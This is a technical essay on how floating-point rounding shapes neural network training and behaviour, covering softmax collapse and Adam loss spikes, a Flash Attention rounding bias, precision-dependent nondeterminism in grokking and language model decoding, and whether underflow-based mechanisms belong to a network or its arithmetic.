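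Several kinds of image classifier went through the same cycle, as did a six-layer linear network trained on 200 CIFAR-10 images, so spikes don't require an activation function. They appeared with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, a similar optimizer, but not with plain gradient descent.

Thilak and colleagues suggested that the norm grows until the loss surface curves too sharply for the optimizer's steps, which then abruptly move the weights elsewhere. Consistent with this, the curvature along the optimizer's path peaked at each transition, and the spikes disappeared when they raised ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵.

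With the larger ε, the network also failed to generalize within 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without regularization such as weight decay, grokking almost always begins at a spike. However, a larger ε shrinks Adam's steps once the gradients are smaller than ε, so the network may have learned too slowly. They also found that networks trained with weight decay generalized about as well and much sooner, with no clear spikes. They had no satisfactory theory of the spikes, and the journal version, *The Slingshot Effect* (Thilak et al., 2024), still called for a new theoretical analysis.

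Nanda and colleagues suspected that the number format caused the loss spikes. According to Liu and colleagues, Nanda's group was the first to link the spikes to numerical instability and noted that lower precision made them worse. Prieto and colleagues later identified softmax collapse but did not show that it caused the spikes.

### How the imbalance grows

Liu and colleagues traced the steps from collapse to spike. In the last layer, each possible answer k has a list of weights, W_k. Leaving out biases, its logit is W_k·h, where h is the list of features. The gradient for W_k is the gradient for logit k multiplied by h. In exact arithmetic the logit gradients sum to zero, so gradient descent never changes W̄, the average of the K weight lists. The average of the features over the training examples is h̄.

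Let r be the total probability that the network gives to the wrong answers. After collapse the logit gradients sum to r instead of 0, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the average weights by

ΔW̄ = −(ηr/K) h̄.

The average weights therefore move in the opposite direction to the average features. The imbalance also reaches the features, because backpropagation multiplies the logit gradients by the weights. It pushes the average features away from the average weights:

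Δh̄ = −ηr W̄.

Each change then makes the other larger. Suppose both averages are single numbers, starting at W̄ = 0 and h̄ = 1, and both coefficients are 0.1.

| Step | W̄ | h̄ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.01 |
| 3 | −0.301 | 1.03 |
| 50 | −58.7 | 58.7 |

Liu and colleagues call this process numerical feature inflation. They prove that both averages eventually grow by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step if the classes are balanced, r changes slowly, and the weights and features have a certain symmetrical arrangement.

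The formula helps explain why plain gradient descent doesn't produce spikes. Just past the float32 collapse threshold, r is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With ten classes and a learning rate of 0.001, the averages would take about 50 billion steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. Adam divides each gradient by a number that can be almost as small as ε, so its effective learning rate can approach 0.001/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. At that rate, the same growth takes about 500 steps. These figures are rough because r keeps changing and Adam's effective rate differs between weights.

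Growth in the two averages doesn't cause a spike by itself, because it adds the same large negative number to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. A spike also requires some examples' margins to fall back below the collapse threshold.

Liu and colleagues attribute this fall to differences between examples. Examples with more probability on the wrong answers move faster along the shared direction, so the features of a class spread out and some end up closer to the boundary with another class. This is the least rigorous step in the account. The proof assumes a symmetrical arrangement in which moving along the shared direction changes no margins, so the fall must come from departures from that arrangement.

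### Why Adam takes such a large step

When an example's margin falls below the threshold, the gradient for its correct answer returns abruptly. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (a) and one of its square (v), and changes the weight by

η a / (√v + ε).

Liu and colleagues estimate the size of this change with a learning rate of 0.001 and an ε of 10⁻⁸. The average gradient is 3 × 10⁻⁹ before the spike, and the returning gradient is 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. At each step, Adam keeps 90% of the old a and 95% of the old v, which gives

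a = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

change = 0.001 × (1.46 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴.

The paper's formula has ε inside the square root, which would give about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Adam adds ε outside the root, which gives the paper's result of 4 × 10⁻⁴.

In the experiment, the last layer's weights typically changed by about 10⁻⁵ per step before a spike. At the spike, the changes clustered around ±4 × 10⁻⁴. Each change is small, but so many weights move at once that the network's predictions become almost random.

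This match supports the account's claims about Adam, but it is weak evidence that rounding is the cause. The estimate is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ whenever a gradient well above ε returns after a long quiet period, regardless of the gradient's size or why it returned. The calculation also doesn't reproduce the small changes before the spike, since a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would give changes of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, not 10⁻⁵.

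### Tests of the rounding explanation

Liu and colleagues then retrained the networks with one part of the process changed at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss computed in float64, weights kept in float32 | No spikes |
| Mean subtracted from the logit gradients, so that they sum to zero | No spikes |
| Adam's ε raised to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer spikes |
| Adam's ε raised to 10⁻⁵ | No spikes |
| Average feature subtracted just before the last layer, using batch normalization | No spikes |
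| All logits kept within 100 of the largest | Spikes remain |
| Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 once the loss reaches zero | A spike at about the same time, then permanent divergence |

The float64 result is the most direct evidence, because only the precision of the loss changed. The second change, zero-sum projection, is more specific. It removes the imbalance that collapse creates without preventing collapse itself, and the spikes disappear. Keeping the logits within 100 of the largest prevents the exponentials from underflowing to zero in float32, so underflow isn't the cause.

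Another experiment separates the effects of rounding and curvature. A network with only 20 units per hidden layer had loss spikes both early and late in float32 training. In float64 training, only the early spikes remained, so curvature can explain those but not the late ones.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the probabilities a network assigns to the correct training answers approach 1. This argument is less decisive, because Adam's stability depends on the curvature divided by the denominator in Adam's update, which also shrinks.

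On CIFAR-10, spikes occurred in all 20 runs of four types of network (five seeds each). ResNet18, an image classifier with shortcut connections that skip layers, had none. Its r fell rapidly, but exponential growth requires r to stay nearly constant. If r falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, the growth is only polynomial.

The measured values of r fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by slowing the fall of r in a ResNet to see whether spikes appear. Liu and colleagues left out linear networks, so it is still unknown whether rounding caused the spikes that Thilak and colleagues saw in theirs.

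### Spikes without a softmax

Similar spikes can occur without softmax collapse. The LessWrong post *the slingshot helps with learning* describes them in small MLPs trained on sparse parity with hinge loss. Hinge loss has no softmax, and it is exactly zero once the network's answer is right by a fixed margin, even in real-number arithmetic.

In these networks the gradient became zero after memorization, but weight decay kept shrinking the weights. Adam's running averages shrank too. Eventually the weights became too small to keep every training answer outside the margin, the gradient became nonzero again, and the optimizer took a step about three times the usual size. In networks trained with cross-entropy, resetting the optimizer's running averages just before a spike made the spike much smaller.

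The common cause is a gradient that nearly vanishes and then returns. Softmax collapse can cause this, and so can weight decay when the loss has a flat region. The post reports no spikes with plain Adam, though Thilak and colleagues found them, and suggests that several instabilities may look alike on a loss curve. A spike alone therefore doesn't prove there was a rounding error, but recomputing the loss in float64 would help tell the causes apart.

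### The same loss without the absorption error

Barron and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, removed softmax collapse without using a more precise format. Standard code calculates the gradient for the correct logit as

1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1,

where m is the logit margin. Their code calculates the same quantity as

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

The denominator still rounds to 1, but this changes the answer by less than one part in ten million. The numerator keeps e^(−m), which float32 can store accurately until it underflows.

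The loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), must be computed with the same care, so Barron and colleagues use log1p, a standard library function that returns log(1 + x) without rounding away a small x.

To make automatic differentiation produce the right gradients, their code subtracts the correct logit from each of the other logits and replaces the correct logit with a constant 0. The correct logit then affects the loss only through these differences, so its gradient is exactly minus the sum of the other logits' gradients.

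The code that Barron and colleagues first published had a different fault. Maaz found that its softmax gave NaN gradients when every logit except the largest was −∞. Such logits are common in transformers, where the first word of a text can often attend only to itself. Applying log1p directly to the sum of the exponentials fixed the fault. Barron and colleagues say the code they used for their experiments did not have it.

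They also corrected a related error in distillation, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's probabilities. When the student started with the teacher's exact weights, the true gradient was zero, so training should have changed nothing. Standard code produced a small nonzero gradient because it computed the two sets of probabilities through different steps. In bf16, Adam amplified this gradient until the student drifted from the teacher and lost test accuracy. With the corrected loss, the student kept its starting weights.

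### How the remedies compare

The corrected cross-entropy equals the standard loss in exact arithmetic, so any difference between them when both are computed in the same number format must come from rounding.

Barron and colleagues compared the losses by training a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 31. The transformer had no LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a list of activations to a standard size. They trained it with AdamW and weight decay on half the pairs for 10,000 passes through the data. They varied the format of the loss and Adam's ε, with three to five seeds per setting.

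They chose to vary ε because it determines how far the margins grow. AdamW stops changing a weight θ when the gradient step balances weight decay:

g/(|g| + ε) = −λθ,

where g is the gradient and λ is the strength of weight decay. While |g| is much larger than ε, the left side has a size of about 1 however small the gradient becomes, so the margin keeps growing. Once |g| falls below ε, the step shrinks with the gradient and weight decay can balance it. The gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so the margin should settle near log(1/ε).

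When ε is 10⁻⁸, the usual default, the predicted margin is 18.4, just above the float32 collapse threshold of 16.6. When ε is 10⁻⁷, the predicted margin is 16.1, which is below the threshold, so training settles before collapse. The predicted margins for the three values of ε in the table below are 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8.

| Loss | Format | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ | Final margins |
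|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | bf16 | 100.0 ± 0.1% | 99.8 ± 0.2% | 98.9 ± 2.4% | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Corrected | float32 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.6 ± 0.7% | 99.0 ± 2.3% | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Corrected | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 99.5 ± 1.1% | 99.0 ± 2.0% | 17.9; 27.4; 36.8 |
| Standard | bf16 | 93.3 ± 7.4% | 94.9 ± 4.9% | 94.2 ± 8.3% | 5.1; 5.6; 5.8 |
| Standard | float32 | 94.3 ± 5.4% | 96.4 ± 5.1% | 96.5 ± 4.3% | 13.0; 15.1; 12.7 |
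| Standard | float64 | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 100.0 ± 0.1% | 97.2 ± 3.2% | 17.9; 27.4; 30.1 |
| Zero-sum projection | float32 | 97.9 ± 3.2% | 48.9 ± 2.6% | 49.3 ± 2.5% | 17.0; 18.9; 18.9 |
| StableMax | float32 | 97.3 ± 4.7% | 95.6 ± 2.0% | 97.3 ± 4.3% | 3,200; 5,661; 6,313 |
| StableMax | float64 | 97.4 ± 4.2% | 96.7 ± 5.3% | 95.6 ± 2.7% | 3,170; 21,252; 2,322 |

With the corrected loss, the margins closely match the prediction in all three formats. With the standard loss, the bf16 margins stay near that format's collapse threshold of 5.5. At the smallest ε, the standard loss also produces a margin below the prediction in float64, because the predicted margin is just above that format's threshold of 36.7.

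Zero-sum projection balances the gradients, which removes the spikes, but it doesn't restore the gradients to their true size. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, standard code gives gradients of 0, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. Subtracting their mean gives −1.02 × 10⁻⁸, 0.51 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.51 × 10⁻⁸, a third of the true values. With 31 possible answers, the correct logit gets only 1/31 of its true gradient. With the projection, test accuracy stalled below 50% for the two smaller values of ε, so collapse can stop a network from generalizing even when there are no spikes.

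StableMax gave about the same accuracy in float32 and float64, so rounding probably doesn't explain why it did slightly worse than the corrected loss. The gap of two to four points is also small compared with the variation between seeds.

The predicted margin applies only with weight decay. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising past log(1/ε). So the prediction can't explain why a larger ε stopped the spikes in Thilak and colleagues' experiments, which used no weight decay. Liu and colleagues' explanation does apply there, because a larger ε limits Adam's effective learning rate.

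### When the spikes help generalization

Some evidence suggests that spikes help. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on modular division, test accuracy rose at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. They suggest that a spike moves the network out of its current solution and lets training resume from a better point.

*the slingshot helps with learning* compared test loss before and after each spike in 100 training runs with cross-entropy on sparse parity. The median log ratio of the loss after a spike to the loss before it was −0.44, a fall of about 35% if the logarithm is natural. Over intervals of the same length without a spike, it was −0.04. But moving the weights the same distance in a random direction gave −0.37, which was not significantly different from the result for a real spike. Any large disturbance of the weights may therefore provide much of the benefit.

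Barron and colleagues found that spikes hurt test accuracy. With weight decay, test accuracy on addition modulo 31 reached about 94% with the standard float32 loss and 100% with the corrected loss. A network without weight decay or LayerNorm, trained to compute a² + b² modulo 97, had reached 61% test accuracy when a spike around step 1,250 cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy followed the same path up to that point and then continued to 85%. On a³ + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

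They attribute the conflicting results to the weight norm. Enlarging the weights before a LayerNorm doesn't change the logits, but it makes later steps smaller relative to the weights. A perpendicular step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 0.6 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 0.06 degrees. In a network with LayerNorm and no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights and so acts like a cut in the learning rate, which can help. In networks with weight decay, the norm is already controlled, so the spikes only interrupt learning.

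This explains only some of the results. Liu and colleagues saw accuracy rise with each spike, even though they used no weight decay and switched LayerNorm off in their main modular division experiments. Their ε was 10⁻⁸, whereas the network that fell from 61% to 23% used 10⁻¹⁶, which keeps Adam's steps large however small the gradients become. The tasks and the length of training also differed. Neither paper tests whether deliberately reducing the learning rate has the same benefit as a spike.

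The studies also make different comparisons. Liu and colleagues compared accuracy before and after each spike, while Barron and colleagues compared the whole run with one that had no collapse. A collapsed network has lost part of its gradient, and a spike temporarily restores it. A spike can therefore improve a collapsed network even if the network would have done better without the collapse. Liu and colleagues don't give the test accuracy of their modular division network with a float64 loss, so their result doesn't show that rounding helped the network overall.

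Truong did compare the formats directly, with the weight norm held fixed. At a high norm, the float32 networks grokked first, even though some of their examples were in collapse. In the runs without collapse, the time to grok rose exponentially with the norm, by about 15% per unit. Extending that trend to the high norm gives roughly 27,000 to 30,000 steps. The float32 networks took 25,000, which is close to the trend, while the float64 networks had not grokked after 60,000, at least twice as long as the trend predicts. The float64 result is therefore the one that departs from the trend, although the paper calls the float32 result "spurious". The trend may become steeper at high norms, in which case collapse gave the float32 networks a shortcut. An accidental cut in the learning rate can't explain the shortcut, because the weights could not grow. The comparison covers only one prime and one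 norm at which collapse occurred.

Few of these comparisons include enough runs to be conclusive. Barron and colleagues used three to five seeds per setting. Their gap between 94% and 100% would be modest evidence alone, but the corrected loss also grokked sooner on all five seeds, and bf16 showed a similar gap. Liu and colleagues list a single seed for modular arithmetic. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports from 300 seeds that changing only the reduction order can change whether a run with the same seed groks. A few runs in each format may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to collapse.

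## What has been observed in larger models and repeated runs

Most of the networks in the grokking experiments were small and trained on every example at each step. Larger networks normally train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data, and usually use weight decay. Liu and colleagues give these as the two main reasons Slingshot spikes are rare in practice. Weight decay limits the growth of the logits, and the variation between mini-batches makes it unlikely that every example is past the collapse threshold at once. The amount of data matters less, since spikes appeared with both 200 and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images when they trained on every image in the chosen set at each step.

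### Collapse without spikes in an image classifier

Liu and colleagues trained VGG11, an image classifier, on mini-batches of 256 images. After a million steps, about half of the training images had a loss of exactly zero, yet there were no spikes. The other half still had gradients for their correct answers, which kept Adam's running averages from shrinking far enough to cause a sudden large step.

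The collapsed images still unbalanced the gradients, and the average features and the logits grew rapidly late in training. Liu and colleagues slowed this growth substantially by removing the average from either the last layer's weights or its inputs. Softmax collapse can therefore occur even when a network's loss curve is smooth.

### Collapse in a language model

They also trained a GPT-style transformer with 110 million weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. They trained it in bf16, computed the loss in float32, and used no weight decay. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 131,072 tokens each.

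In each step, about 4,000 tokens, or 3%, had a loss of exactly zero. These tokens were highly predictable, such as "org" in "example.org" and "last" in web forms that ask for a first and last name.

Barron and colleagues say margins as extreme as those in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training, though they give no measurements. The two accounts are compatible, because 3% is a small share and large language models usually train with weight decay. Collapse would be more common if the loss were computed in bf16, where the threshold is much lower.

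### Why the logits grew more in float64

A more precise loss reduced the growth of the logits in the image classifiers but increased it in the language model. After 100,000 steps, the language model's mean logit was 183 with a float32 loss and 498 with a float64 loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute the reversal to word frequencies. The mean logit for a token equals W̄·h, where W̄ is the average of the last layer's weight lists and h is the list of features. In CIFAR-10 all the classes are equally common, but a few tokens make up much of any text. These frequent tokens can pull W̄ and the features in the same direction, so each makes the other grow and the mean logit rises. Softmax collapse slows this rise by pushing W̄ away from the features. A float64 loss prevents most collapse, so the mean logit rises faster.

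The explanation fits the direction of the change, but a rough calculation suggests that collapse should make little difference to W̄. Just past the float32 threshold, a collapsed token unbalances the gradients by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so 4,000 of them contribute about 0.0002 in total. A single token predicted with probability 0.5 has a gradient about 2,000 times that total for its correct logit. An ordinary token's gradients do add up to zero, but they can still move W̄ because Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately.

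Liu and colleagues found that removing W̄ stabilized the logits. This doesn't identify the cause, because the mean logit is zero whenever W̄ is zero. They also report only one value for each format, so some of the gap may be due to variation between runs. A more specific test would use Barron and colleagues' corrected loss in float32. If collapse was limiting the logits, the mean logit should again reach about 498.

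Neither value shows which model predicts better, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Very large logits can still lose precision in bf16. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so a last layer that outputs logits in that range cannot represent differences smaller than 2 between tokens' logits.

### A rounding bias in Flash Attention

Rounding can also disrupt training before the loss is computed. In a transformer, attention combines information from different tokens by taking a weighted average of lists called values, with weights from a softmax over scores. Flash Attention, a widely used method, computes this average in blocks to save memory.

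For more than two years, people training GPT-2 models with Flash Attention in bf16 had reported that the loss could suddenly explode after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, reproduced the failure in a 12-layer GPT-2. They replayed the same batches in the same order in every run and changed one part of the computation.

| Change | Training |
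|---|---|
| Whole text processed as one block | Failed |
| Flash Attention used only in the second layer | Failed |
| Standard attention used only in the second layer | Stable |
| Attention output computed in float32 for six of the heads | Stable |
| Only the sum of weighted values computed in float32 | Stable |

The last change shows that the error arises in a single sum. The software weights each value by e^(score − largest score), adds the weighted values, and then divides by the total weight. Any token with the largest score therefore has a weight of exactly 1, so if two tokens tie for the largest score, both their values enter the sum unchanged.

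Rounding to nearest usually produces errors in both directions, which tend to cancel. But in Qiu and Yao's example, the large terms add up to −4.703125, exactly halfway between the bf16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. Smaller terms bring the sum to about −4.70399, so it rounds to −4.71875. Most of the values for this feature were negative, so the small terms usually made such ties round to the more negative number. When the large terms didn't end in a tie, rounding only removed the small terms, which caused a much smaller error in the opposite direction.

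The backward pass reuses the rounded output to calculate gradients. Qiu and Yao found that the resulting errors pushed the weights in similar directions for many tokens and at successive steps. The errors accumulated, the weights grew abnormally, and the loss exploded.

When several scores tie for the largest, the remedy is to subtract a number greater than that score from every score, which keeps all the weights below 1. If the largest score is 3, for example, subtracting 6 gives the tied tokens weights of about 0.05. In exact arithmetic, the later division cancels the extra subtraction, so only the rounding differs. With the remedy, the GPT-2 model trained in bf16 for 600,000 steps without the explosion, and a larger GPT-2 did the same for 100,000 steps.

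This is strong evidence that biased rounding caused the failure. Qiu and Yao saw consistent results on three types of processor. However, they studied only one kind of failure, in GPT-2, and left open whether the same bias affects other architectures or 8-bit formats.

### The same seed with a different number of threads

Rounding errors with no consistent direction can also change the result of training. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Yoshiyuki Ootani measured how often this happens in a transformer with 11,856 weights, small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Its task was addition modulo 10, and Ootani counted a run as grokking if accuracy on unseen pairs ever reached 70%.

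Each comparison used the same seeds in both conditions, so runs with the same seed had the same starting weights, training pairs and batch order. In the first comparison, Ootani increased the number of processor threads from one to four, which changes only the reduction order. The second compared a CPU with a GPU, both using float32.

| | One thread or four | CPU or GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 300 | 100 |
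| Runs that grokked | 74 and 81 | 86 and 85 |
| Seeds whose outcome changed | 49 | 19 |
| 95% interval for the difference in rate, in percentage points | −6.9 to +2.2 | −7.8 to +9.8 |

Twenty-eight seeds grokked with four threads but not with one, and 21 grokked with one but not with four. Going from one thread to four lowered one seed's best accuracy from 80% to 0% and raised another's from 25% to 100%. Four and sixteen threads gave identical results on every seed because the software added the numbers in the same order.

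The seed still had some influence. If the two runs for each seed had been independent, with the same overall rates, their outcomes would have differed for about 115 of the 300 seeds and 25 of the 100. Changing the thread count therefore preserved much of the seed's effect, while moving to a GPU preserved less.

Some of the changed outcomes may reflect a difference of only a few answers. The task has 100 possible pairs, and the reported accuracies suggest that about 20 were left for testing, so each answer changes accuracy by about five percentage points. When Ootani varied the 70% cutoff by ten points either way, the number of changed outcomes ranged from 45 to 62 for threads and from 8 to 23 for the GPU. The overall rates still did not differ significantly.

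These experiments showed no sign that one reduction order was better for grokking, but a difference of a few percentage points remains possible. Ootani does not settle whether networks with many more weights are as sensitive.

### Language models that give different answers

A trained language model can also produce different text when its arithmetic changes, even with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding has no randomness because the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a different batch size can be enough, because slightly different sums can change the choice between two tokens with nearly equal logits. In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), running eight copies of a prompt together changed Qwen3-8B's output from the 58th token onwards, while batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the same output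 as the prompt alone. The example covers only one prompt, so it does not show how often such changes happen.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation across those combinations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

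| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Output length in tokens, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so even the largest value equals fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation in bf16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

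The changes begin where two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points. The model bases each later token on the text so far, so one different word can change everything after it. Longer chains of reasoning give this more chances to happen.

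Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared bf16 with float16 on the same hardware. The generated text differed for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. In one set of 100 prompts, 59 gave different text, and for 30 of those the top two tokens were exactly tied in bf16 at the point measured.

Different text often led to the same result. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote short programs, the two formats produced identical text for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% either both programs passed the tests or both failed. The model solved about half the problems, so the matching results can't be explained by it failing nearly all of them. Results on school mathematics were less stable. Changing the format changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer was correct for 19% of the problems.

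### Sensitivity is not use

These results show that language models are sensitive to rounding, but not that they use it. A network uses rounding only if removing the rounding removes a capability. Murphy's grad1 network meets this standard, because it lost most of its accuracy on MNIST without the rounding.

Counting changed answers cannot distinguish a model that uses rounding from one that is only sensitive to it. Suppose that 19 of 100 answers change when a model runs in higher precision. If ten become wrong and nine become right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but if all 19 become wrong, the model may have relied on rounding. The test therefore has to compare average accuracy with and without the rounding, and the difference has to be larger than the usual variation between runs.

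Changing the batch size is a poor test of whether a network uses rounding to compute, because it changes the order of the sums but keeps the coarse rounding of bf16. A network could rely on that rounding and keep its ability at every batch size. For example, Murphy's grad1 contains no long sums, so its shape doesn't depend on the reduction order. Comparing bf16 with float16 is also insufficient, because both round coarsely.

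Running the model in float32 is a better test, because it leaves bf16 weights unchanged. Yuan and colleagues ran their models in float32, but the standard deviations they report measure how much the results vary, not whether the models became less capable. Du and colleagues recomputed the last layer in float32 whenever the top two tokens were almost tied, about 1% of the time. They checked two models on the programming problems and saw no loss of accuracy. This is only weak evidence against use, since nearly all of the computation still ran in 16-bit formats.

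A benchmark average could also hide the loss of one narrow skill, so a search for this use of floating-point arithmetic would have to compare many tasks separately. None of these studies searched a deployed language model for a capability that disappears in higher precision, so their results don't show whether deployed models use floating-point arithmetic this way. It is unclear whether anyone else has done such a search.

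## Whether the mechanism belongs to the network or to its arithmetic

Suppose someone copies the trained weights of Foerster's digit classifier to a computer that keeps subnormal numbers. If flush-to-zero supplies the network's nonlinearity, the same weights will compute a different, almost exactly linear function on that computer, and the copy will misclassify many digits that the original classified correctly.

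One description is that the mechanism belongs to the machine, because the weights don't produce it on other machines. Another is that the network computes with a threshold function, which happened to run on underflow but could run on other hardware. A third, for networks that grok, is that the arithmetic influenced their training but has no role in what they compute afterwards. Each description fits some of the known cases better than others.

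### Weights need an arithmetic

A list of weights doesn't determine a function until someone specifies how to multiply and add. People usually assume real-number arithmetic, and the resulting error is usually negligible. Under that assumption, Foerster's network would be a linear classifier, which would almost certainly have been less accurate than the network he trained.

The same assumption appears in theories of how to interpret networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a mathematical account of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, and begins with the claim that real-valued vectors, activation functions and weights account for everything a deep learning model does. Taken literally, this is false of Foerster's classifier, which has no activation functions and does something its weights could not do in real arithmetic. The difference between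 real and floating-point arithmetic also affects safety guarantees. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that a property verified in real arithmetic can fail when a computer runs the network.

However, any program computes something different if the meaning of its operations changes. A program that adds 100 and 100 gets 127 in saturating signed 8-bit arithmetic and 200 with 16-bit integers. Most programmers would say the switch to 16 bits changed the program. By the same reasoning, the flush setting is part of Foerster's network, and the usual description by layers and weights is incomplete.

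This objection is right about what the network is, but it doesn't make the network easier to move to another system. A saturating operation's specification includes clipping, but Foerster's code is not enough to reproduce his network. A reader would also need to know how TensorFlow's developers compiled its operations in 2017.

Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) lists four "nearly independent" levels of description, one more than his later book on vision. The extra level lies between the algorithm and the hardware, and there an algorithm "is committed to particular mechanisms". In Foerster's case, the computation is digit classification, the algorithm is three layers with thresholds, the mechanism that carries out the thresholds is underflow, and the hardware is a graphics processor. Marr added that the choice of mechanism depends on the available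 hardware, as it did for Foerster, who picked 2¹²⁵ to suit float32.

### Writing the threshold into the network

On the scale of ordinary activations, flush-to-zero acts as the function T, which returns 0 for any value between −1/2 and 1/2 and leaves other values unchanged. A programmer could therefore delete the division by 2¹²⁵, use T as an activation function, and run the network on any computer. The result would be an ordinary nonlinear network, and if the derivation of T is right, it would give almost the same outputs as the original.

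Matching outputs would not be enough to show that the rewritten network works in the same way, because two very different programs can compute the same function. Geiger and colleagues' theory sets a stricter standard. In their terms, a causal model is a set of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that sets each variable from the others. An intervention forces a variable to take some value or changes its rule. A high-level model H is an exact description of a low-level model L if

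τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i under consideration.

Here Solve gives the values of all the variables, τ translates the state of L into a state of H, and ω translates the intervention. So changing the low-level model and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the high-level model. Geiger and colleagues mention assembly code as an example of an exact description that leaves out details of the hardware that runs it.

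This definition doesn't require real numbers. The variables of L can hold float32 values, and its rules can include rounding and flush-to-zero. The theory therefore applies to Foerster's network even though the opening remark about real-valued vectors doesn't.

The exclusive-or network made of two such units is small enough to check by hand. It computes u₁ = x₁ + x₂ and u₂ = 0.4(x₁ + x₂), and returns T(u₁) − 2.5 T(u₂). An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but gives a chosen unit the value it would have on another input. For example, the network can be run on (1, 1) with the second unit given its value from (1, 0).

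- On a machine with flush-to-zero, the second unit supplies 0, so the output is 2 − 0 = **2**.
- The description with an explicit threshold also predicts **2**.
- A description with the same units and no threshold predicts 2 − 2.5 × 0.4 = **1**.

The explicit threshold therefore predicts what happens when someone interferes with the inside of the network, as well as the outputs for ordinary inputs.

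The theory also allows a high-level model to merge several low-level values into one, as long as nothing later depends on the difference. In Foerster's first layer, flush-to-zero itself does this merging. It replaces both 0.1 and 0.4 with zero, so no later layer can depend on the difference between them.

Geiger and colleagues connect merging to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, underflow is too specific an explanation of why Foerster's network read an image as a 3, because any operation that set the same values to zero would have produced the same answer. But the flush setting does explain why the network gave a different answer on another computer.

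### Underflow and rounding can carry out the same algorithm

Philosophers call it multiple realization when different physical systems carry out the same function in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the idea in the philosophy of mind to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that pain could not be one kind of brain state, because animals with very different brains seem to feel it. Supporters often compared minds to software that runs on different hardware.

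Exclusive-or is a small example in floating-point arithmetic. One network uses underflow and returns T(S) − 2.5 T(0.4S), where S = x₁ + x₂. Another uses R, which rounds to the nearest whole number by adding and subtracting a large constant, and returns S − 2R(0.4S). When the inputs are 0 or 1, each network adds them and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. The table shows how much each network subtracts.

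| S | Subtracted using underflow | Subtracted using rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Whether this is one algorithm realized twice depends on which differences count. Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different realizations of a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they remove corks. By the same reasoning, running Murphy's grad1 on two processors with identical float16 rounding does not give two different realizations. Underflow and rounding are a better candidate for different realizations, because they produce the necessary zero at S = 1 in different ways.

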